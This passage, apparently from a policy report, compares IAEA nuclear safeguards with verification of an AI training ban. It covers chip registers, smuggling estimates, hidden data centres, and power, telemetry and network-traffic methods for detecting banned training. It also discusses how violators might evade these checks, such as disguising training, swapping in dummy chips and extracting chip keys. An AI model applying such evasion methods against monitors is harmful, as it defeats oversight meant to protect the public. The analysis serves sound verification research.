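| Libya | Western intelligence and an intercepted cargo (2003) | Libya's own disclosure, then inspections | About 20 |
| Syria | Israeli and American intelligence, made public after the bombing (2007) | Uranium particles and the IAEA's 2011 judgement | About 6 or 7 |

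The last column gives the approximate time between the start of the secret work and the agency's first solid information. For North Korea, the three years are counted from its first undeclared separation, and the agency had no inspectors at the plant for most of that time.

### Why a few particles are enough

The IAEA developed environmental sampling, its main tool for checking whether declarations are complete, after the discoveries in Iraq. In 1991 inspectors there wiped dust from equipment and found uranium with so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. The agency made the technique a regular part of inspections in 1996.

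To take a swipe sample, an inspector rubs a ten-centimetre square of cotton cloth over surfaces such as floors and equipment and seals it in a bag, then takes several more from the same place. According to *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002), the IAEA prefers swipes to soil or water samples because they are small and collect dust inside the building, before wind or rain can dilute it. The agency has reported that its laboratories analysed about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

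Mining and milling don't change the natural 0.7 percent share of uranium-235 in uranium, so a particle with a 60 percent share must have come from enriched material. Even a plutonium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, weighing a few trillionths of a gram, contains about ten billion atoms, enough for an instrument to measure.

For uranium, analysts fire a beam of ions at the dust, which knocks charged atoms loose, and a mass spectrometer sorts these by weight. Analysts then compare the counts of uranium-235 and uranium-238 at each spot to calculate each particle's enrichment. If a cloth held 999 equal-sized particles of natural uranium and one of 90 percent uranium-235, dissolving them all together would give an average of about 0.8 percent, and nobody would suspect bomb-grade material. Measuring each particle separately would reveal the highly enriched one.

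Cleaning a nuclear plant seldom gets rid of the evidence. Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's environmental sample laboratory, compared it to cleaning a kitchen, where some speck always remains. But inspectors have to get into the building, and a state can remove the whole site, as Iran did at Lavisan-Shian.

The method's sensitivity also makes contamination a problem. To catch mistakes, the agency packs its kits in a clean room, sends copies of a sample to different laboratories, and includes blank cloths and cloths with known contents. Even a correct result identifies the material without showing how it got there. Iran could plausibly blame imported parts for the particles at Kalaye, and the agency needed about two years and help from other governments to check that explanation.

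### Wider access and outside information

Iraq also led to the Additional Protocol. The Board approved its model text in 1997, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), whose co-author Laura Rockwood was the model text's principal author. States that join must declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories for centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting, and can take swipe samples there.

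Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement covered neither the Kalaye workshop, where Iran made centrifuge parts, nor the heavy-water plant at Arak. The Protocol covers both kinds of work, and inspectors relied on its access rules for their 2019 and 2020 visits, when Iran was applying it voluntarily. South Korea disclosed small unreported enrichment experiments in 2004 while preparing its first declaration under the Protocol. But joining is optional. Syria never brought the Protocol into force, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

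Satellite images are useful mainly once somebody knows where to look. Agency staff bought commercial images of Natanz after receiving its coordinates. Old images can show what a site looked like before its owner disguised it, as in North Korea. Analysts can also misread satellite images, as they did at Tarmiya, where they saw a large industrial site but guessed the wrong industry.

Trade data can reveal a purpose that is not clear from any single purchase. Iraq had bought 240,000 magnet spacers, 300 tons of aluminium tubing and machines with fittings that only a centrifuge maker would want. Much of the equipment had other uses, and some manufacturers may not have known who the customer was. In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency noticed reports that the government was trying to buy leaded windows and remote-handling arms abroad, which are used to work with highly radioactive material.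 The drawings of the planned Arak reactor showed no rooms for such work. Iran then acknowledged that it planned two such rooms.

The biggest change the IAEA had to make was in its attitude to intelligence. Before 1991 its directors' policy was not to work with intelligence agencies, and Davis and Kay think it would probably have turned down their information if anyone had offered it. Fischer considers the use of satellite images against North Korea a useful precedent. But governments still choose what to share and when. Neither Israel nor the United States told the IAEA about the Syrian reactor before it was bombed, when an inspection could have settled what it was.

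### Do inspectors find secret programmes?

In these five cases, inspectors seldom found the hidden programme first. North Korea was the only one where the IAEA's own measurements gave the first proof of a false declaration, and American satellites had found the reactor there years earlier. In the other four states, the first clue came from spies, defectors, exiles or war. An inspectorate enforcing an AI ban would probably need similar leads to know which sites to inspect.

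Inspectors did turn suspicion into evidence that governments could act on. The Iraqi defector's account became much harder to deny once inspectors had photographs of the trucks. Iran repeatedly changed its story as samples and records contradicted it, and the agency described its cooperation in that period as "limited and reactive".

Inspectors can also show that a tip is wrong. In October 2003 they visited three locations in western Tehran that news reports had linked to enrichment, and saw no sign of it. In March 2003, before the American-led invasion of Iraq, the agency correctly told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were forgeries, and that it had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme. American and British intelligence had been wrong. Intelligence agencies had also missed Iraq's electromagnetic programme in the 1980s, so their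 work cannot replace inspection.

The old failures are only a partial guide to the present system. Iraq's programme and most of Libya's predate swipe sampling and the Additional Protocol. Syria's reactor came later, but Syria had no Protocol in force, so inspectors had little right to go looking for it.

South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, is a more encouraging case. It let inspectors go "any time, anywhere", and Mayhew and colleagues write that this allowed the agency to reconstruct the past programme and check that nothing remained. Inspectors can do a lot to establish that nothing is hidden when a government wants them to succeed.

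A list of discovered programmes also leaves out governments that considered cheating but gave up because they expected to be caught. The risk of detection affected even some that went ahead. Iraq's scientists told inspectors that they had rejected one enrichment method partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. Iraq's cheating around its inspected reactor yielded only about 6 grams of plutonium, while a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, and it spent billions on separate plants instead. Safeguards on its declared material had made a bomb slower and more expensive to pursue.

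No one can say how many governments inspections have deterred, because most NPT members may never have wanted a bomb, and others had allies to protect them or couldn't afford one. The list also excludes any programme that has stayed secret.

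## Can AI chips be tracked as uranium and plutonium are?

The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting hold of them is the hardest step in making a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adds that the two metals are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Advanced AI chips are also hard to get, and a developer needs a lot of them, so plans for limiting AI tend to focus on chips as safeguards focus on plutonium. But chips aren't radioactive, and companies have already sold millions of them without any international register.

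### Few makers, few owners

Most leading AI chips come from a handful of factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to the processor. Monitors would have few sites to watch, and a state would find it very hard to copy this industry in secret.

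Chip design is becoming a little less concentrated. Nvidia is still the largest designer, but Google holds chips equal to about 5 million H100s, with almost 4 million of that from its own designs, according to the research group Epoch AI. China also makes AI chips, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on them, though Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives it only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

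Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Seventy-two percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover roughly four-fifths of it.

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace has held, the total sold will be around 50 million by the end of 2026. Outsiders have to work these numbers out from revenue and prices, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range of about a factor of two. The manufacturers' order books would give inspectors a much better count,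 at least of who first bought the chips.

### From the factory to the register

Scher and colleagues propose to start tracking new chips in the factory. Monitors would follow the memory and the processor through production, testing, packaging and assembly, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Monitors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large amount of fast memory and their special circuits for multiplying matrices. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

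Chips already in use would take more work to track. Each government would order owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents to report them, then compare the reports with the sales records of chip designers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The resulting register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them.

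Next, the chips would have to be kept in monitored buildings. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, with cameras and inspectors added. Owners of small clusters would send their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Under the plan, monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest could take two years, although the treaty text gives states 120 days for every cluster above 16. The drafters evidently doubt that anyone could find the smallest clusters by that deadline.

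After that, an owner would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a working chip as broken and keep it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check that chips haven't been moved. Inspectors could start counting them and installing cameras almost immediately. Alternatively, a server could send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

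The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so that no other device could answer for it. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a decoy near the servers and run the real chip somewhere else. Current chips aren't secure enough to stop a determined government from extracting the key, and Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that good protection would take two to five years to develop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does, because no hardware can withstand every attack by a state.

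Krawec judges IAEA tools by how complex they are, whether they need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to run them, and how long they would take to set up. On these criteria, the inventory that a chip register needs rates low until a treaty gives someone the power to demand it. Krawec suggests keeping the inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations, so that companies would be more willing to hand them over.

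Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can already report more to the IAEA than they have to, such as exports of uranium concentrate, and AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe their models' abilities and risks, but companies can stop at any time. A public database gets the highest rating. It would be modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day with news, scientific papers and social media posts. Software sorts the items by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard them by hand. An AI version could include patents and chip shipping data, and Epoch AI already does part of this using customs records and company accounts.

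### How many chips would be enough?

For chips, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be the number needed to train one model at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Training doesn't use chips up, so this number depends on how long the violator is willing to wait.

One H100 running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic would need about 11,700 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would together need about two years.

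Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so half speed is a more reasonable assumption. The job then takes 23,400 chip-days, or about 780 chips running for 30 days. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips would cost about $24 million.

| Time allowed | H100s needed at half speed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3,340 | $104 million |
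| 1 month | 780 | $24 million |
| 3 months | 260 | $8 million |
| 1 year | 64 | $2 million |
| 4 years | 16 | $500,000 |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. On that assumption, all the chip numbers and costs in the table would halve.

States would update the register only every 90 days, so someone who removed 260 chips the day after an update could finish a forbidden training run before the next one, unless cameras or inspectors noticed first. If chip monitors followed the reasoning behind the IAEA's timeliness goals, they would need to detect a loss of 780 chips within a few weeks and a loss of several thousand within a few days.

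One such quantity of chips is much less alarming than 8 kilograms of plutonium, because it would train a model with a third of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. If the drafters had set the limit at the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, a one-month run at that limit would take about 15,600 chips costing nearly $490 million, and monitoring would be much easier.

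### What a count can and can't show

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measurement error at a reprocessing plant can hide a theft. If a data centre's register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,220, then 780 are missing.

An operator might leave dummies in place of the missing chips. Inspectors could look for them by testing chips at random, as they do with cans of plutonium. If 780 of the 100,000 were dummies, testing about 300 would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. The test would have to run the chip, for example on a calculation, because it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do. Inspectors would also have to count the chips in nearby data centres at about the same time, or use cameras, so that operators couldn't lend each other chips for the visit.

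Chips are harder to trace than uranium once they have been removed from a building, because they give off heat while running but leave no residue. Inspectors at an emptied building might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but they couldn't learn which chips had been there, or for how long, by wiping surfaces as they do at uranium plants. The 780 chips would come in about a hundred servers, which would fit in one or two trucks, whereas Iraq needed about a hundred trucks to move its magnets.

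Even a perfect count at declared sites would miss undeclared chips. If the register covered 99.9 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing 20,000 would be enough for about 25 forbidden runs in a single month. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem, since a small percentage of a very large stock is enough to matter, but theirs comes from measurement error rather than gaps in a register.

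### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock, a third of China's AI computing power, and about 850 times the 780 chips needed for a one-month run.

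Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations alleged were diverted or missing, and scaled this up to account for undetected smuggling, giving about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, giving about 700,000. Dealers sell fairly openly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

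The two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had noticed between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, and it chose 25 percent as the middle value based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

One case resembles an unexplained loss at a plutonium plant. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press investigators, but Nvidia's staff found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The 50,000 missing chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The size of the gap was clear, as it never was to the accountants at Tokai, but the count couldn't show where the chips were. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

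In a larger case, American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting servers with $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Sellers' own checks don't always catch smuggling. One order of 2,400 chips was so big that Nvidia sent people to inspect the installation, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

Trade statistics can provide an independent check on chip shipments, much like the IAEA's comparison of shipments with receipts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. A gap that large is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but the buyers can't be identified from it.

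These numbers don't measure the share of chips that would escape a treaty register, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and the Chinese authorities have no reason to look for them. If China joined an agreement, its police could start with the dealers who advertise online. The worry is that a Chinese government could join and still run a secret project, using hundreds of thousands of chips whose last known owner, according to the manufacturers' records, was a company in another country. Inspectors faced a similar problem in North Korea in 1992, when they had to check a declaration about plutonium produced before they arrived.

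### Finding a hidden data centre

The largest data centres are almost impossible to hide. Colossus, the forerunner of Colossus 2, cost about $7 billion and in March 2025 drew about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A site like that needs transmission lines and substations, gives off a lot of heat, and is visible to satellites.

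A cluster of 780 H100s would draw only up to about 1.1 megawatts, as much as about 900 households. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the data centre roughly doubles that. Analysts guessed wrong about Iraq's Tarmiya plant even though it had transformers for about a hundred times as much power.

Scher and colleagues judge how useful each method of finding clusters would be to foreign monitors. "Somewhat" means that a method helps but monitors can't rely on it.

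| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Somewhat | No | No |
| Electricity use | Very | No | No | No |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Watching the black market | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Spies and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |

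These are judgements, not test results. On this scale, remote sensing stops working somewhere between 10,000 and 100 chips, and the 780 chips needed for a one-month run are well within that range.

Even at large sites, high power use doesn't prove that a building is a data centre, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants use as much power as big data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. Burying the power lines would do little to hide a site, since satellites would see the digging. Ansari points out that electricity data can't by themselves distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Infrared cameras can pick out a hot building, but they can't show what kind of computing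 is happening inside. To find the smaller sites that matter here, monitors would have to visit many ordinary buildings for each real one.

Partly for these reasons, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips and their suppliers rather than searching for secret buildings. They also expect violators to spread a training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that many data centres never train AI, so a search for buildings would turn up many irrelevant ones.

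Purchase records are the best way to find a small cluster if the buyer used normal channels. Their "very useful" rating for clusters as small as 16 chips seems generous given Epoch AI's findings on smuggling. A buyer with $24 million could buy from one of the Chinese dealers, some of whom take orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time. Police could pose as dealers to catch private buyers, but the drafters don't expect this to work against a government.

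Tips are the other main source, since a data centre needs chip suppliers, electricians, cooling engineers and AI researchers, and any of them might talk. Once monitors have an address, a challenge inspection is very reliable, because anyone inside can recognise the racks and cooling equipment at once. The inspectors have to arrive quickly, though. The Additional Protocol's 24 hours' notice is enough for inspectors looking for uranium particles, but in that time an operator could load a hundred servers onto a truck.

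Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more guarded about tips. They treat the search for hidden data centres, and for large collections of chips spread over many places, as a separate task from checking known ones. For the whole job they propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough if governments fully developed it:

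| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Could give the clearest view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors for power use and the like | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Needs trusted computers to analyse the results |
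| Whistleblowers | Simple and ready now | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | One state can do it alone | Hard for others to check |

Satellite images and public information are only supplements in this scheme, because the six layers are more robust. But network taps and power sensors monitor only the chips they are attached to, so they can't reveal a cluster that inspectors haven't found. Finding hidden clusters therefore depends heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign monitors, partly because they expect governments to sign a ban only when many people are already frightened of AI, and engineers who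 share that fear would be more likely to report a secret project. This argument is reasonable, but it is weakest in countries where informers risk prison, which are also where foreign monitors would need them most.

### How far the nuclear record helps

Baker (2023) makes the most detailed case that nuclear experience should encourage AI negotiators. The study covers non-proliferation treaties, American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on weapons, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious cheating, such as developing a banned type of missile. Weaker earlier systems did fail, notably IAEA safeguards without the Additional Protocol. Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors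 have managed.

Baker reaches this conclusion by considering the likely objections. Companies and governments would worry about revealing where their data centres are, but nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. Inspections would cost money and disrupt work, but by Baker's rough calculation no more than nuclear inspections do. Chip users would also worry about their data. Baker thinks researchers could develop secure ways to inspect a chip without exposing what is on it, but doesn't claim that any exist yet. The hardest part of developing them is finding a way to show what the chips are computing.

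The record may be less encouraging than it seems, because it leaves out undiscovered programmes and comes partly from states that were willing to accept the Additional Protocol.

Scale is a bigger problem for the draft ban. Baker's conclusion applies to training that takes thousands of specialised chips, and Baker and colleagues limit their six layers to thousands of chips running for several months. The draft's limit is 10^24 FLOP, which 780 chips could reach in a month, or 64 in a year. Monitors would have to work well below the scale covered by these studies' hopeful conclusions. Similarly, the test-ban treaty forbids explosions far smaller than the 500 tonnes that its network can reliably recognise.

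Baker also recommends that governments start with a limited system that they can extend quickly. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet inspectors checked medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Starting early matters more for chips than it did for missiles, because inspectors will later have to use old sales records to trace every chip sold before monitoring begins, and quarterly sales of computing power more than double each year.

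## Can inspectors tell a banned training run from permitted computing?

An H100 chip can train a new model, answer customers' questions with a finished one, or simulate the weather, so inspectors could find every registered chip in place while a banned training run was under way. For data centres that monitors know about, Baker and colleagues divide the task of ruling this out into checking that the declared work happened as the operator described and checking that the chips did nothing else.

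Test-ban monitors face a similar problem because earthquakes and explosions both shake the ground. They tell the two apart by comparing different kinds of seismic wave. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another example from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, without opening the missile.

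### How training differs from other work

In each training step, the chips first run a batch of text through the model, which is called the forward pass. In the backward pass, they work out how each weight should change to improve the result, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. They then change the weights in the optimiser update. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much energy for the same amount of text, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

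The weight update is the easiest phase of training to recognise. Its speed depends mainly on the chip's memory, so the arithmetic circuits have less to do and power use dips briefly. Researchers can also record as much training as they like, whereas seismologists had to learn from the tests that governments carried out.

Monitors need to recognise training and also estimate roughly how much has taken place, because the draft doesn't restrict runs below 10^22 FLOP. One H100 at half speed would take about 234 days to reach that limit, and 234 of them would take about a day.

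### Measuring power and memory use

Nvidia's chips already report nine measurements, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and reading them once a second doesn't slow the chip down. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these measurements during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from laptop to data-centre models, and built a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, and almost as often with only five seconds of data.

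They also disguised training in 20 ways, testing the classifier each time on a disguise it had no examples of. It was right about 92 percent of the time on average, and 43 percent in the hardest case. When the disguised training ran on several chips at once, as any large run would, it was right at least 99.6 percent of the time. But the readings come from the operator's own machines, so the result depends on chips that protect the readings from tampering. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that this protection does not yet exist.

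Inspectors could bring their own instrument instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, the H100's successor, and recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had no examples of. A second test, which looks for the dip in power at each update, raised detection of the hardest kind of disguised training to at least 98 percent.

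Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to check whether a chip was doing its declared work, rather than whether it was training. Inspectors would record the current while the chip did each kind of declared work, and a monitor would then raise an alarm at anything that didn't resemble the recordings. Kimpson's monitor had recordings of a chip reading prompts, writing answers and idling, but none of training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

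An alarm of this kind means only that something undeclared ran. The monitor signalled an alarm almost continuously during ordinary scientific computing, because nobody had declared that work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under IAEA safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

The method depends on good recordings, so inspectors would have to witness them being made, cover every declared kind of work, and repeat them on several days. When Kimpson used recordings from one short session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. A monitor that raises no alarm might be faulty, so inspectors would also need to test it with known training runs, much as the IAEA tests its laboratories by sending them cloths with known contents.

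Kimpson's error rates, like Gargiulo and Kulp's, come from a single chip. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would come to more than 11,000 an hour. But a run of 10^24 FLOP would keep about 780 chips busy for a month, so inspectors could concentrate on long alarms that affect hundreds of chips at once. This works only if false alarms occur at random, and some don't. When Kimpson tried one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers, it labelled every recording of prompt-reading as training, and a chatbot service reads prompts all day.

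### Using electricity to estimate the amount of computing

A power meter could also help inspectors judge how much computing has taken place. They would subtract the energy that the declared work should have used from the metered total, as in a plutonium balance. But the energy needed for one operation varies a good deal, for instance with the number format and the chip's voltage, which weakens the estimate.

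Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden computing could go undetected even with a perfect meter. In the worst case it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so inspectors would learn very little from the meter alone. The figure fell to 5.9 percent of that capacity if inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions applied.

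If that percentage also held for H100s, the uncertainty at a site with 100,000 of them would equal the full output of 5,900 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two days. At a site with 1,000 chips, it would equal the output of 59 chips, which would need more than six months. Big nuclear reprocessing plants pose the same problem.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines the power use of whole buildings. Thousands of chips in a training run work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, which a program can search for in readings from an outside meter. In simulations using power readings from a mathematical model, the program could detect training hidden among declared inference. The method has not yet been tested on a real data centre.

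### Limiting the traffic between machines

Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it on different machines, each with different text. After every step the copies have to combine their changes to the weights, so the machines exchange huge amounts of data. Copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in data traffic between training and answering customers for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. In training, at two bytes per weight, each copy of the model would send about 1.3 terabytes of changes per step and receive as much. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 270 gigabytes a second in total. A group of 72 chips answering customers would need to transfer only about 1.4 megabytes of text a second, nearly 200,000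 times less.

They then tested the idea on four A100 chips in two machines. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, while generating text sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, so they suggest a limit of 1 megabyte a second. They also tried a training method designed to need less communication. It cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the alarm still detected it.

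Monitors could use such a limit as an alarm, or enforce it as a cap that makes large training runs impractically slow. They would have to allow exceptions, because loading a finished model onto the chips briefly exceeds the limit. Engineers could install the software in a few weeks, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin's version runs on the operator's own machines and relies on the operator's honesty. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo has prototyped limits that run on separate hardware.

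The limit is aimed at large pre-training runs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not settle how well it would work for reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training that consists largely of inference. The draft also caps post-training of existing models, so monitors would need other methods to enforce that cap.

### Checking work without seeing it

Power and traffic meters can suggest that a site is doing its declared work, but a full check requires examining the models and code, which a host will not show to a rival. An inspector who saw the equipment that Brazil hid at Resende would still have had to build their own, but one who copied a model's weights would have the finished model.

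Nuclear negotiators faced a similar difficulty with warheads, because a detailed measurement of a warhead's radiation can reveal its design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed "information barrier" equipment, in which a detector and a computer examine a closed container and show inspectors only whether it passed. The computer can check agreed properties, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a template recorded from a genuine warhead. No treaty has yet used the equipment. Kimpson's recordings of declared work serve as the template, and Kimpson notes that the hard problem with warheads is showing that the item used to make the template is authentic.

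Power and traffic meters protect secrets fairly well because they don't read what the chips are processing, though researchers have worked out parts of a model's structure from a chip's magnetic signals. A host might reasonably ask inspectors to use a slower probe. Inspectors might lose little by agreeing, since Gargiulo and Kulp found that reducing their probe's 10 million readings a second by a factor of 256 barely weakened detection.

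*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Each fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.

The device would calculate the hashes and send only those to the inspectors. The host could confirm this because a splitter in the optical cable would give it a copy of the signal. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to send the matching data to a secure computing facility. The facility would check that the data matched the hashes and re-run the work, without showing the inspectors any of it.

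Inspectors can keep the number of checks manageable by choosing records at random, as they do with cans of plutonium. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The hashes cover only what crosses the boundary, so inspectors would still need other methods to learn whether the chips had done undeclared work inside. They would also have to make sure the building had no other connection to the outside.

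Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of it in software, and they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention two groups that have prototyped simpler network taps.

### Re-running the work exactly

Re-running a computation gives inspectors a clear yes or no only if the result matches the original, and AI chips often seem to give slightly different results for the same input. They round after every addition, so the order of additions matters. If a machine keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the software or the number of requests the chip handles together.

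*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that differences between an original run and a re-run are mostly predictable. If inspectors know the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is spread over the chips and how many requests ran together, the re-run matches the original in every bit. The exception was some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

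Inspectors wouldn't need the same chips as the operator they are checking. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, and in one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. With random sampling, tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough to check a very large service. The tests covered only inference, not training.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), from the company Gensyn, is the best demonstration for training. The team trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s for about a month, using software that fixes the order of every addition. Anyone can re-run a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash, and many people together could check the whole run.

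This exactness made training about five times slower. The run was also small, at a few times 10^21 FLOP, below the draft's threshold for any oversight. The project shows that exact checking works for training, but it leaves the secrecy problem unsolved because Gensyn published the data and weights.

Another approach is to build the barrier into the chip. Some chips support confidential computing, which means they can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of what ran there. Ansari judges that this needs more research before inspectors could use it to verify a large training run, because current versions don't cover work spread over many chips.

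### Inspectors on site, and what is ready

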